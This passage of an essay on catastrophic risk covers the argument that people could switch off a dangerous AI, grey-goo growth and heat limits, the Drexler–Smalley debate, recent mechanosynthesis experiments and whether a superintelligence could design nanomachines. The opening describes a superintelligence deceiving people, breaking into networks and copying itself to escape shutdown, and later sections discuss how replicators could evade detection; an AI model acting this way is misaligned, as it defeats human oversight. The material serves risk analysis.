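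According to the *checkpoints argument*, people will have many chances to prevent a takeover. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, tamper-proof doomsday computer is "don't build one". Others say that an AI would need people to supply its electricity and chips until the whole economy was automated, or that somebody would notice the danger and switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues think that chances to intervene would help little once a superintelligence existed, since it could make money, deceive people, break into computer networks and store copies of itself in many places. They think not building it is a more promising approach, but doubt that developers would recognise the danger or agree to stop. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined.

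Their reply gives too little attention to the closure problem. An AI can steal money and copy itself within hours, but if it killed everyone before machines could run the whole economy, it would soon lose its power supply. This dependence protects people from extermination, but not from an AI that kept them alive and working, and it would end if companies automated the economy for profit. Laboratories are also somewhat more willing to stop than they were in 2023. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack, though only for two weeks.

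## Grey goo: how fast replicating machines could consume the biosphere

Grey goo would consist of machines small enough to copy themselves out of leaves, soil and flesh, with living things supplying both their raw materials and their fuel. An army of robots, by contrast, would need mines, factories and a power grid, and people would have years to watch it grow. In the video game series *Horizon*, robots that feed on living matter strip the planet bare, and an automated system revives the human species centuries later. Nobody has built such machines, and scientists dispute whether anybody could. How fast grey goo would spread if it did exist can be partly worked out from physics.

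### Drexler's replicators

Eric Drexler described the danger in *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that alarmed Joy when he reread it. The book is about assemblers, hypothetical molecular machines that build objects by putting atoms or molecules exactly where a design specifies. An assembler that could build another assembler would be a replicator. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle (2004) quote in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Drexler imagines a replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals. It has a billion atoms and places a million a second, so it copies itself in 1,000 seconds, about as fast as a bacterium. After ten hours there are 68 billion replicators. If the chemicals did not run out long before then, the replicators would outweigh the Earth in less than two days.

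Those replicators are harmless because they cannot live outside the bottle. Drexler feared others that could. He wrote that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", perhaps after a simple laboratory accident. They need not be grey or gooey. Drexler used the name to make the point that replicators able to wipe out life might be less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass. (He later came to think that nobody had much reason to build them.)

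### Two hours at full speed

Robert Freitas, who had studied the self-copying lunar factory two decades earlier, answered Joy within weeks. His paper, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000), assumes the machines exist and examines what would limit them. "Ecophagy" is his word for the consumption of the biosphere by replicators. The online magazine Edge reported that the paper had already gone to the officials in charge of President Clinton's nanotechnology initiative.

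The machines would consume living things rather than rock. Freitas assumes they consist mostly of diamond-like carbon, and carbon makes up about 23% of living matter by weight but only 0.03% of the Earth's crust. Rock is also nearly useless as fuel, because its natural radioactivity yields less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while the machines would need at least 100,000.

Freitas's smallest plausible replicator has about 70 million atoms, weighs 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms and copies itself in about 100 seconds. He puts the mass of all living things at 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. If all their carbon went into machines, the machines would weigh about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. With unlimited food, a starting mass *M*₀ grows like this:

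*M*(*t*) = *M*₀ × e^(*t*/*τ*)

Here *τ* is the replication time. The formula supposes that every part of a half-built copy starts work as soon as it is ready, so the total mass grows by a factor of e (about 2.718) in each replication time. The time to consume the biosphere is then:

*t* = *τ* × ln(1.2 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 76*τ*

At 100 seconds per replication this is 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours.

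| Time since the first machine began | Total mass of machines |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7 grams |
| 1 hour 30 minutes | 480 tonnes |
| 2 hours | 32 billion tonnes |
| 2 hours 6 minutes | 1.2 trillion tonnes |

If copies started work only when complete, the population would double every 100 seconds and need 109 doublings, which would take three hours. With Drexler's replication time of 1,000 seconds, the formula gives 21 hours. Freitas also considers a replication time of one second, which would let the machines consume the biosphere in 76 seconds, but he thinks they probably couldn't work that fast.

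### Distance and scarce ingredients

The formula assumes that food is always within reach. A population that starts in one place soon eats everything around it, after which only the machines at the edge can go on copying themselves. Machines this small would travel at roughly the speed of the wind, which Freitas takes as 10 metres a second. If they start from *N* evenly spaced sites, the least time they need to cover the Earth's surface, of area *A*, at speed *v* is:

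*t* = √(*A* ÷ *N*) ÷ *v*

Freitas calculates that replicating machines would take about 30 days to consume the biosphere if they started from one site, 3 days from 100 sites, 6 hours from 10,000 and 40 minutes from a million. Distance would therefore greatly slow an accidental release, but would hardly slow an attacker who had spread the machines around the world beforehand.

The machines might also run short of particular elements, which is the closure problem again on a very small scale. Published designs for parts of such machines contain up to 8% sulphur by weight, while the human body, which Freitas uses to represent living matter, contains about 0.2%. He calculates that waiting for sulphur could slow copying by a factor of up to 41. Even then, replicators that would otherwise copy themselves in 100 seconds could consume the biosphere in under four days. A designer might also find a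 substitute for sulphur, so the shortage offers little protection.

### The heat limit

Freitas found a much tighter limit in waste heat. The machines would give off heat as they worked, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a surface of area *A* at absolute temperature *T* radiates a power of:

*P* = *A* × *ε* × *σ* × *T*⁴

The constant *σ* is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity, *ε*, measures how well the surface radiates, and Freitas uses 0.97, the value for soot. For the whole Earth this gives:

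*P* ≈ 2.8 × 10⁷ × *T*⁴ watts

The Earth receives 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts from sunlight and, with no other source of heat, radiates the same amount at 281 kelvin, or about 8°C. At 285 kelvin it radiates about 1.85 × 10¹⁷ watts. To keep warming within 4°C, the machines can therefore give off about 10¹⁶ watts, some 500 times humanity's present energy use. Freitas chose 4°C because he thought climatologists would immediately notice that much warming.

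He supposes that the machines give off 100 megajoules (MJ) for every kilogram they process. For the whole biosphere that comes to 5 × 10²³ joules, so:

Time = 5 × 10²³ ÷ 10¹⁶ = 5 × 10⁷ seconds

This is about 19 months, which Freitas rounds to 20. His equation is meant to give the length of the last doubling, but he puts the heat of the entire biosphere into it, so the answer makes better sense as the time for the whole conversion. The row of his table for 4°C of warming, with the times converted from seconds, is:

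| Heat per kilogram | 0.1 MJ | 1 MJ | 10 MJ | 100 MJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest time | 14 hours | 6 days | 2 months | 19 months |

He knows of no design that could achieve the figure on the left.

On his assumptions, the machines could not consume the biosphere in two hours, because the last 100-second cycle would heat the Earth's surface to more than 3,000°C, burning their food and wrecking the machines themselves. To keep warming within 4°C, machines that copied themselves every 100 seconds would have to stop growing exponentially when their total mass reached about 10 million tonnes, or 0.0002% of the biosphere. Each doubling after that would take twice as long as the one before.

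### How much heat could the biosphere give off?

The weak point in this calculation is the figure of 5 × 10²³ joules. Elsewhere in the paper, Freitas calculates that burning the entire biosphere would release about 10²³ joules, a fifth as much. His machines could get the rest of their energy from sunlight, but that would not warm the planet further, because his equation already counts all sunlight as heat. Only the chemical energy in living things should count, and at 10¹⁶ watts the machines could release it in about four months.

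The 100 MJ figure comes from Drexler, who gave it per kilogram of finished product. Freitas applies it to every kilogram of living matter, although he says only 23% of that would become machines. Applying it only to the machines gives 1.2 × 10²³ joules, close to the energy in the machines' food. Freitas's numbers are therefore fairly consistent, but they lead to four months rather than 20.

More recent figures for the mass of life shorten the estimated time again. In 2018 the biologists Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated that all living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, half of Freitas's 1.1 trillion. Freitas also overstated the energy in living things by multiplying their full weight, much of which is water, by the energy in a kilogram of wood. Correcting both errors reduces his total to the roughly 2 × 10²² joules that an AI could get by burning the biosphere.

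Only the first row of the next table uses Freitas's own total. The other rows are calculated by putting the lower energies into his equation, and the last column shows the results if the planet is allowed to warm by 19°C.

| Heat released in all | Time within 4°C of warming | Time within 19°C of warming |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²³ joules (Freitas's figure) | 19 months | 4 months |
| 10²³ joules (the chemical energy he finds in living things) | 4 months | 3 weeks |
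| 2 × 10²² joules (the same, with the corrections) | 3 weeks | 4 days |

To finish in three weeks, the machines would have to use only about 36 MJ for each kilogram they built. This is demanding but not far-fetched, since Freitas calculates that plants use 38 MJ to fix a kilogram of carbon. Machines that needed 100 MJ per kilogram would have to make up the difference from sunlight, which would take about two months at 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, the rate Freitas gives for machines covering all the world's land.

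These figures are rough. Carbon that the machines burned as fuel could not become part of their bodies, so, as Freitas notes, the conversion might never be complete. That carbon could escape as carbon dioxide, but the living things it came from would still die. The Earth's average emissivity is lower than soot's, which by Freitas's estimate makes the planet lose heat more slowly and adds about 40% to the times. However, the equation assumes that the planet reaches its new temperature at once. Air and sea take time to warm, so the machines could exceed the limit for a while.

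Freitas answers that last point by arguing that the heat would stay near the food. 10²³ joules would warm the oceans and the top kilometre of land by only about 0.01°C if the heat mixed evenly through them. But the machines would be working on leaves and trunks, under a thin layer of still air that insulates well. If they ate everything in 10,000 seconds, heat could escape through a centimetre of this air only if one side were about 7,000°C hotter than the other. With his 10²³ joules, the conversion would have to take about eight days to keep that difference to 100°C, so local heat rules out a conversion in hours but not in weeks.

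### Finney's seeds

In May 2000, members of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for technology enthusiasts, argued about the paper. The cryptographer Hal Finney admired Freitas's numbers but not his conclusions. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) called the 20-month case absurd because it assumes that the machines would limit their growth to avoid notice while consuming whole cities. He also thought 100 MJ was too high for a weapon whose designer wanted to avoid giving off heat. At 10 MJ, the time falls from months to weeks.

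Robert Bradbury, who had commented on drafts of the paper, replied in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (Bradbury, 2000) that Freitas had only set general limits. He doubted that any machine could be both fast and energy-efficient. Chemistry that wastes little energy has to proceed slowly, in nearly reversible steps, whereas moving molecules quickly wastes energy as heat. This is a serious objection to the 0.1 MJ column of Freitas's table, but a weaker one for machines about as efficient as plants.

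The next day Finney made his strongest point, about an attacker who scatters billions of machines across the world before any of them begins to grow. He calculated that when the machines had warmed the planet by 4°C, they would be only six or seven doublings from producing enough heat to bring it to the boiling point of water. (Without his rounding, it is just over five.) At 100 seconds a doubling, people would have about ten minutes between the warming that was supposed to alert them and the heat that would kill them.

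The claim that the planet would boil depends on Freitas's inflated energy figure. By his numbers, it takes 5 × 10²¹ joules to warm the atmosphere by 1°C. Even if none of the heat escaped, 10²³ joules would warm it by about 20°C, and the corrected 2 × 10²² joules by about 4°C. Living things do not contain enough energy to boil the planet, but the machines would release that energy where the living things are, and the effect on the ground would be like burning every forest and field within a few days. Finney was right that exponential growth leaves very little time between the first clear sign and the disaster.

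Bradbury answered that the machines could not grow evenly, because deserts, polar regions and the oceans have too little for them to consume. They would form hot spots in fertile areas, where satellites could find them. Instruments around the world could also sample air and water for by-products such as nitrogen oxides. He thought people irrational enough to want to end all life were very unlikely to have the means. Someone, evidently Finney, replied in the same thread that fertile land alone could hold many billions of seeds, and that nobody could attack so many hot spots one by one.

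Heat would give much better warning of an accident in one place than of a release at many sites. At 100 MJ per kilogram and 100 seconds per copy, each kilogram of machines gives off a megawatt of heat. Machines that escaped from a laboratory would reach a tonne after about 80 minutes and give off a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large power station. They would then spread no faster than the wind. With a billion scattered seeds, each patch would weigh only about 10 kilograms when the planet reached the 4°C limit, and a sixty-fourth as much ten minutes earlier. Bradbury said the real issue was whether the machines arose naturally or somebody had designed them to escape detection.

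### Killing without digesting

In *New paper on Grey Goo problem* (McCluskey, 2000), posted to another mailing list, Peter McCluskey questioned whether the machines had to release the heat at all. He suggested that they could carry it away from the advancing edge to ground they had already stripped, or break living matter down gently at first and leave the reactions that release more heat for later. They might turn only 10% of what they consumed into new machines and store the rest in a kind of stomach. Destruction could then spread about ten times as fast as Freitas's heat limit suggests, which would cut the three-week figure to about two days.

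McCluskey's argument matters a great deal for extinction because wheat that machines have cut to pieces cannot feed people, even if its carbon has not yet become diamond. Famine would begin long before the conversion was complete, and it would probably kill most of the people the machines had not already consumed.

People on ships, in Antarctic stations or in bunkers would last longer. They could still breathe, since burning the whole biosphere would use up only about 0.5% of the oxygen in the air. But they would have no farmland to return to, only their stores and whatever they could grow behind sealed doors, and a single machine that got in could destroy those too. Every group of survivors would face this threat, so it is easier to see how grey goo could kill them all than how a war between robot armies could. If the machines could not cross a desert or digest some kinds of plant, they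 might leave enough life to support a few thousand people.

### Under the sea and in the air

Freitas considers several ways the machines could multiply before attacking living things. In the "grey plankton" scenario, they grow on the seabed by feeding on deposits of frozen methane, then come ashore. These deposits hold about ten times as much carbon as the biosphere. He thinks instruments could detect the machines once they together weighed about 20,000 tonnes, because their heat would change the water temperature by 1°C over a depth of 100 metres.

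This estimate is much too optimistic because it is based on a perfectly still deep sea, where heat moves only by conduction. The machines would give off 0.005 watts per square metre, about a tenth of the 0.05 watts per square metre that Freitas reports already flows out of the Earth naturally. In still water, that natural flow would make the temperature change by 10°C every 100 metres. This doesn't happen because moving water carries the heat away, and the same movement would hide the machines' heat until they were far more numerous.

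"Grey dust" machines would float in the air, build copies of themselves from its gases and run on sunlight, killing life below by blotting out the Sun. Ultraviolet light breaks chemical bonds, so each machine would need a shield. Freitas estimates that the smallest practical machine would be about half a thousandth of a millimetre across and would copy itself in about 46 minutes. Starting from a single machine, and ignoring the time needed to spread, the dust would block 1% of sunlight after 1.85 days and effectively all of it after 2 days, leaving people who first noticed it at 1% about three and a half hours to respond.

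Freitas believes that sensitive dust monitors could raise the alarm much earlier. He proposes that a million towns each send up 88 kilograms of defensive machines carrying fine nets, which would sweep the atmosphere in about a day. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a message that Bradbury reproduced, doubted that military replicators would wait for the nets. He also objected to Freitas's assumption that one broken bond would disable a machine. A hardier design could be smaller, and smaller machines would copy themselves faster.

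### What early warning depends on

Freitas concluded that every scenario he examined seemed to permit early detection "by vigilant monitoring". The monitoring would have to start before the attack, and he recommended continuous infrared surveillance from satellites. The newest American weather satellites, which are good at spotting wildfires, scan almost half the globe in infrared every ten minutes. But a population of machines that doubled every 100 seconds would grow 64-fold between scans. Eugene Leitl, another contributor to the Extropians thread, added in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (Leitl, 2000) that satellites can detect only what is in their line of sight, and that well-designed machines would at first hide and spread.

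If the machines grew slowly, their heat would be hard to detect. If they took ten years to consume the biosphere and released the corrected 2 × 10²² joules, they would warm the planet by less than 0.03°C, too little to distinguish from ordinary changes in the weather. But they would have to destroy a tenth of the living world every year, and people would notice the missing forests. If they went much more slowly, plants might grow back as fast as the machines consumed them. Freitas estimates that nature could replace between 0.4% and 10% of all living matter a year. The best evidence of slow machines would therefore be the damage itself, along with samples of soil and water.

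People would also need a way to stop the replicators they detected. McCluskey pointed out that AIDS, wildfires and invading armies have all done enormous harm after people knew about them. Freitas relies on defensive machines at least as sophisticated as the attackers, deployed in advance. He argues that the defenders would have the easier task, since destroying a complex machine takes less energy than building one. In his most ambitious scheme, 10²¹ defenders inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. Finney called this a mismatch between defenders that can patrol every cell on the planet and attackers less efficient than grass. By the time anyone could build such a system, he wrote, grey goo "could have wiped out the world ten times over". According to Freitas and Merkle, Joy thought any shield against grey goo looked "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine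 people trying to use it.

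## Whether self-replicating nanomachines can be built

Freitas's limits matter only if somebody can build grey goo. The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1996, insisted that nobody ever could, in a dispute that began over Drexler's assemblers. Grey goo would also have to work outdoors, which is much harder than working in a factory.

### What a free-living replicator would have to do

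An assembler would pick up a reactive molecule, carry it to a chosen spot and press it there until a bond formed. Researchers call this *mechanosynthesis*. The machine controls which atoms meet, whereas in ordinary chemistry molecules drift through a liquid or gas and react with any suitable partner they hit.

An assembler that copied itself would also face the closure problem. As *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out, a semiconductor plant cannot make another semiconductor plant. An assembler in a factory would at least have help with everything else:

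| Need | In a factory | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Mains electricity | Sunlight, or fuel that the machine finds and burns |
| Materials | A few purified chemicals | Leaves, soil and flesh, with thousands of kinds of molecule |
| Instructions | A computer sends them | Each machine carries and copies its own |
| Surroundings | Clean and steady, perhaps a vacuum | Water, oxygen, dirt and ultraviolet light |

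Bacteria give some idea of how complex a self-replicating machine would have to be to survive on its own. In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with only 473 genes, close to the fewest a cell can manage with, but it grows only in a rich broth. *Pelagibacter*, a sea bacterium with one of the smallest sets of genes of any free-living organism, has about 1,350. A machine that ate forests would have to do far more than *Pelagibacter*, which only absorbs simple nutrients from seawater.

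### The Drexler–Smalley debate

Smalley set out two objections in *Scientific American* in 2001. The *fat fingers* problem was that an assembler would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, and because the fingers are also made of atoms, they would not fit into a space a few atoms wide. The *sticky fingers* problem was that an atom would often cling to the finger that held it, so the assembler could not release it in the right place.

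Drexler and several colleagues replied that the ribosome, found in every living cell, is a counterexample. It joins amino acids into proteins in the order that genes specify, and neither problem stops it. An assembler would hold whole molecules, whose atoms stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours.

In 2003 Drexler and Smalley debated the question in four letters, published in *Chemical & Engineering News* with an introduction by Rudy Baum (*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, 2003). Smalley agreed that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry, but said that they do it in water and cannot make steel or a crystal of silicon. He argued that an assembler that used them would have the weaknesses of a living thing, and that one without them would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

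Drexler's factories would contain no enzymes, only computers, conveyors and positioning devices. A machine would avoid most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until they were in the right place. He expected it to perform a million steps a second, as reliably as a computer switches its circuits. Smalley, unconvinced, wrote that pushing two molecules together would certainly cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and that the reactions that worked would make "a very, very short list".

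Neither Drexler nor Smalley proved his case. The ribosome shows that a machine can build molecules without fingers of any kind, but it is soft and works in water, so it is a poor precedent for a rigid machine working in a vacuum. There were hardly any experiments to decide between Drexler's calculations and Smalley's experience as a chemist.

Smalley's argument counts more against industrial uses of assemblers than against the risk of extinction. He thought a water-based assembler could make little beyond "the meat and bone of biology". It could not make a radio, for example, but grey goo would only need to make copies of itself. If Smalley was right, people could still face a dangerous replicator, although it would be an engineered organism and not a machine.

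Smalley had read 30 essays by Texas schoolchildren, nearly half of whom assumed self-replicating nanobots were possible, and he accused Drexler and his circle of having "scared our children". Drexler thought that calming the public with false claims of impossibility would eventually backfire.

### Factories instead of replicators

By the time of these letters, Drexler no longer thought that molecular manufacturing needed free-living replicators. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that a *nanofactory*, a machine full of fixed molecular tools, would be simpler and more efficient. Production could still grow exponentially, because a nanofactory could make parts for more nanofactories, but a nanofactory could not move, live off natural materials or evolve. They concluded that governments could and should ban anything resembling a runaway replicator, since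 industry would lose nothing.

Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, called the grey goo scenario "an obsolete distraction" and regretted its catchy name. He thought fewer people would have noticed it if he had called it "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". He also wished he had sooner described a bulky desktop machine with a fan and small rubber feet, which would have been harder to mistake for a swarm of insects. He still held that physical law permits runaway replication, but he thought the chief danger was what people would choose to do with powerful technology in a competitive world.

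This is a good answer to Joy's fear of an accident, because a nanofactory would stop as soon as somebody unplugged it. It is a much weaker answer to the threat of a deliberate attack. Phoenix and Drexler say that a replicator would be very difficult to build and that there would be little incentive to build one, but Finney's attacker, who scatters seeds across the world, has an incentive. He would not obey a ban, and the tools in a nanofactory might make his work easier.

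The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology, and they held a workshop for experts. According to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003), many participants thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. The more cautious final report, published in July 2004, found no evidence that anyone would develop such machines in the foreseeable future, and gave far more attention to whether tiny particles and carbon nanotubes might be toxic. Its judgement about self-replicating machines has held up for more than twenty years, but it doesn't establish whether they are possible.

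### What bacteria show

The physicist Richard Jones made the best argument from biology in Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology*, also in 2004. He pointed out that human-scale designs fail when engineers shrink them. A tiny object moves through water as if through a thick liquid, is constantly shaken by the surrounding molecules, and sticks to the first surface it touches. Cells have evolved to exploit these conditions. The shaking brings their molecules together, and the molecules fold under the same surface forces that would jam miniature gears. Jones did not think Drexler's rigid machines would break any law of physics, but he considered them the least likely route to success.

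Grey goo would have to outcompete living organisms, and Jones said he would be very surprised if people could build something that did. He thought it unrealistic for at least 20 years because biologists had a "parts list" for the cell but little idea of how the parts worked together. Their understanding is still incomplete, and the scientists who made the 473-gene bacterium did not know what 149 of its genes did.

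Some bacteria can copy themselves about as fast as Drexler's imagined replicators, but in billions of years they have never overrun the planet, because their food runs out and viruses and other microbes attack them. If a small change to an ordinary bacterium could make it eat everything, that change would very probably have evolved by now.

The same record is much less informative about machines unlike any bacterium. Evolution works by small modifications, each of which must be good enough to survive, so it has never produced designs that are useless until they are complete, such as a jet engine. Predators and decay are also weaker checks on a diamond-like machine, since no organism has evolved to digest one. The survival of complex life is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because if a replicator had ever stripped the planet bare, nobody would be here to discuss it.

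Aircraft outfly birds, but they depend on people to build and refuel them. Grey goo would have to feed itself and reproduce in the wild, and no human invention has done that better than a living thing.

### Building with single atoms

The usual tool for handling single atoms is the scanning tunnelling microscope. It holds a sharp tip so close to a surface that electrons cross the gap, and the current reveals where the atoms are. In 1990 two IBM researchers used one to spell "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms, which were only loosely bound to the metal beneath.

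Working with strong chemical bonds has been slower. In *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025), Joseph Lyding describes a method that uses electrons from the tip to knock chosen hydrogen atoms off a silicon surface. He wrote that thirty years after its invention, it was still the only way to make things on silicon with atomic resolution. Researchers use it to position the phosphorus atoms in experimental quantum computers. It resembles stencilling more than assembly, because the tip only clears a space, and gas molecules then land there at whatever angle they arrive.

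A Canadian company, CBN Nano Technologies, has since come much closer to what Drexler described. Freitas and his co-author Ralph Merkle both work on the project. One old obstacle was that nobody could be sure which atoms were at the end of the microscope's tip. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) made the probe flat and stood tall molecules on the surface facing it. Each molecule acts as a tip that images the probe, and can also take atoms from the probe or add atoms to it. With the voltage at zero, so that only mechanical motion drove the reaction, they removed a single chosen hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 attempts.

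Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the method to build carbon structures on silicon. They removed two hydrogen atoms from the silicon, pressed a tool carrying a pair of carbon atoms against the gap, and pulled the tool away, leaving the pair behind. They placed nine pairs to form an X of 18 atoms. They also added a second pair to one already in place, making a four-carbon structure that nobody had reported before.

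In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same tool on bare silicon, where it was much less predictable. It left its pair of carbon atoms behind in 107 of 197 attempts, and in many of the others it pulled out a silicon atom. They then made a new version with shorter legs and a carbon atom in place of the germanium atom that had held the carbon pair. The new tool removed a silicon atom every time.

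| Operation | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | 96% |
| Place a pair of carbon atoms | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair to four atoms | 27 of 32 | 84% |
| Remove a silicon atom with the new tool | 163 of 163 | 100% |

These results count against Smalley's claim that pushing molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction. With a suitable tool on a prepared surface, pushing them together usually produces the intended reaction, without water or anything like an enzyme. His prediction that the list of possible reactions would be very short is better supported. The table contains only three kinds of operation (removing hydrogen, adding carbon pairs and removing silicon), and all the results come from one company.

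Building a replicator would require far greater reliability. Multiplying the four carbon success rates gives a 70% chance of completing a pattern of eight atoms. Freitas's smallest plausible replicator has about 70 million atoms, which would take 35 million transfers at two atoms a time. To have an even chance of finishing without a mistake, a machine could fail only about once in 50 million transfers, whereas Cowie and colleagues failed about once in 15. Correcting mistakes along the way would relax this requirement, and Blue and colleagues picked up some stray silicon atoms, but they call this preliminary.

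Current methods are also much slower than Drexler's machines would be. Researchers locate a tool, line it up, then approach in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre, taking a new image after each step. Assuming ten minutes per transfer, 35 million transfers would take more than 600 years, compared with 35 seconds at Drexler's million steps a second.

The work also depends on a lot of equipment that cannot be made by the same methods. Most of the operations took place at 4 kelvin (−269°C) and all of them in a vacuum, and none of the experiments made progress towards a machine that could survive outdoors. Chemists make the tools by conventional synthesis, and each carbon-carrying molecule delivers its carbon only once. The products so far are patterns and pits on silicon, with no moving parts and no diamond.

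Joy's forecast of a breakthrough within 20 years was wrong on any ordinary reading, because in 2020 nobody had an assembler or a clear path to one. The breakthrough could generously be dated to 2025 or 2026, about six years late, but only if these experiments lead to assemblers. Controlling 18 atoms is weak evidence that they will.

In his open letter, Drexler used one of Smalley's own sayings against him: a scientist who calls something possible is probably underestimating how long it will take, and one who calls it impossible is probably wrong. So far, Drexler does seem to have underestimated the time needed, and Smalley is beginning to look wrong about what is impossible.

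### Could a superintelligence design them quickly?

Interest in grey goo has revived because of a claim that this slow progress reflects the limits of human researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for years that a superintelligence could design custom proteins, have an ordinary laboratory make them, and use them to build a first generation of simple machines. Those would build better ones, ending in "diamondoid bacteria" that multiply using sunlight and the elements in air. The first step resembles the route Drexler proposed in 2003, which also began with molecular machines in liquid. Phoenix and Drexler found no motive for building such machines, but a misaligned AI would have one.

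*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers the objection that self-replicating nanomachines sound fantastic by pointing to algae, which are already solar-powered, self-replicating factories a few thousandths of a millimetre across or less. It also argues, as MIRI does, that the need for experiments probably wouldn't slow a superintelligence much.

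Algae show that tiny solar-powered replicators are possible, but not that anyone could design a new kind quickly or make one from anything harder than protein. Yudkowsky now tends to say "covalently bonded" instead of "diamondoid", meaning that strong chemical bonds would hold the whole machine together. Weak forces hold a protein in its folded shape, so a covalently bonded machine could be tougher than a bacterium. Critics reply that a protein's chain is itself covalently bonded, and that some proteins have extra bonds across the folds. Yudkowsky is no longer committed to diamond, but no laboratory knows how to build the alternative either.

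Critics think experiments are the bottleneck. The best-known sceptical investigation is *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023) by titotal, a pseudonymous physicist who simulates matter at this scale and consulted Philip Moriarty, an experimenter in the field. titotal judged that research on building with diamond this way had mostly stopped. Readers replied that private companies were still working on mechanosynthesis, and CBN's papers have since shown that the wider field was more active than it looked.

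The deeper objection is that nobody can calculate how such machines would behave. The computing needed for a standard high-accuracy method of quantum chemistry grows with the seventh power of a system's size, so a system ten times as large takes 10 million times as much. Faster approximations exist, but mechanosynthesis can depend on differences too small for them to calculate reliably.

In CBN's experiments, whether the first tool would leave its carbon behind depended partly on which of two bonds was weaker. Blue and colleagues calculated their strengths as 5.213 and 5.184 electronvolts, a difference of about half a per cent. That was too close to predict the result, so they had to run the reaction. But reasoning did help them design the next tool. They expected carbon to hold more firmly than germanium, and the new tool worked in every trial. A better designer might need far fewer experiments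 but still need some.

Much depends on how large a share of the work is waiting. Suppose a project would take people a time *T*, and they would spend a fraction *f* of it waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks *s* times as fast, but has to wait just as long, will finish in:

Time = *T* × (*f* + (1 − *f*) ÷ *s*)

If *T* is 30 years and *s* is 10,000, the speed MIRI imagines, the AI needs 15 years when experiments make up half of the work, 18 months when they make up 5%, and about 12 days when they make up 0.1%. An AI could shorten the wait by running many experiments at once and choosing them well. But it could not test the second generation of machines before the first one worked, and Yudkowsky's plan has several generations.

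His defenders reply that scientists once said similar things about proteins. No known method can efficiently solve the general mathematical problem of how a chain of amino acids will fold. Yet in 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratories could measure them, using learned patterns instead of simulating every atom. Researchers have since used related programs to design new proteins, including working enzymes. A superintelligence might find similar shortcuts for harder materials, and the difficulty of exact simulation would not rule them out.

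This is the strongest reason to doubt that experiments will always limit how fast the work goes. However, AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had already measured over half a century. Covalently bonded machines have no such archive, only a few hundred reactions of the kind CBN has performed, so an AI would have to collect most of the data itself. Protein designers also still have to make their candidate proteins and discard many that fail.

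An AI that had to work quickly would therefore make much more progress with proteins and living cells than with diamond machines, because biology already provides the data and a working replicator.

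## Engineered plagues and mirror organisms

Of the three technologies that worried Joy, biology is the only one whose replicators already exist. Robots and nanomachines still face the closure problem, but a microbe gets its materials and energy from whatever it infects. As Joy observed, genetic engineering uses the cell's machinery to copy its designs.

Bill Joy had several concerns about genetic engineering, including its effect on farming and the chance that it would divide humanity into unequal species. His main concern was that someone would create a "White Plague", whether in war, by accident or as an act of terrorism.

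The name comes from a novel that Frank Herbert published in 1982. A molecular biologist goes mad after a bomb kills his family, and makes a contagious disease that kills only women. He releases it in the countries he blames and tells everyone else to seal them off, but it spreads around the world. Half of humanity could survive such a disease, but the species would still die out within a lifetime if no women were left. In the novel, humanity survives because some women live through the plague in isolation and researchers find a cure.

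Joy remarked that we are lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. Past attacks only partly support his fear. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and years to work, yet its biological attacks caused no known deaths. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army laboratory had sent them, although some experts doubt it. If the FBI was right, he was the kind of expert Joy had in mind, but the anthrax did not spread from person to person.

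### What stops a pandemic

Epidemiologists measure how contagious a disease is by its *reproduction number*, *R*, the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune. As people recover or die, each new case finds fewer people to infect, and the epidemic starts to shrink before it has reached everyone. In the simplest textbook model, the share of people who escape infection, *s*, satisfies:

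*s* = e^(−*R*(1 − *s*))

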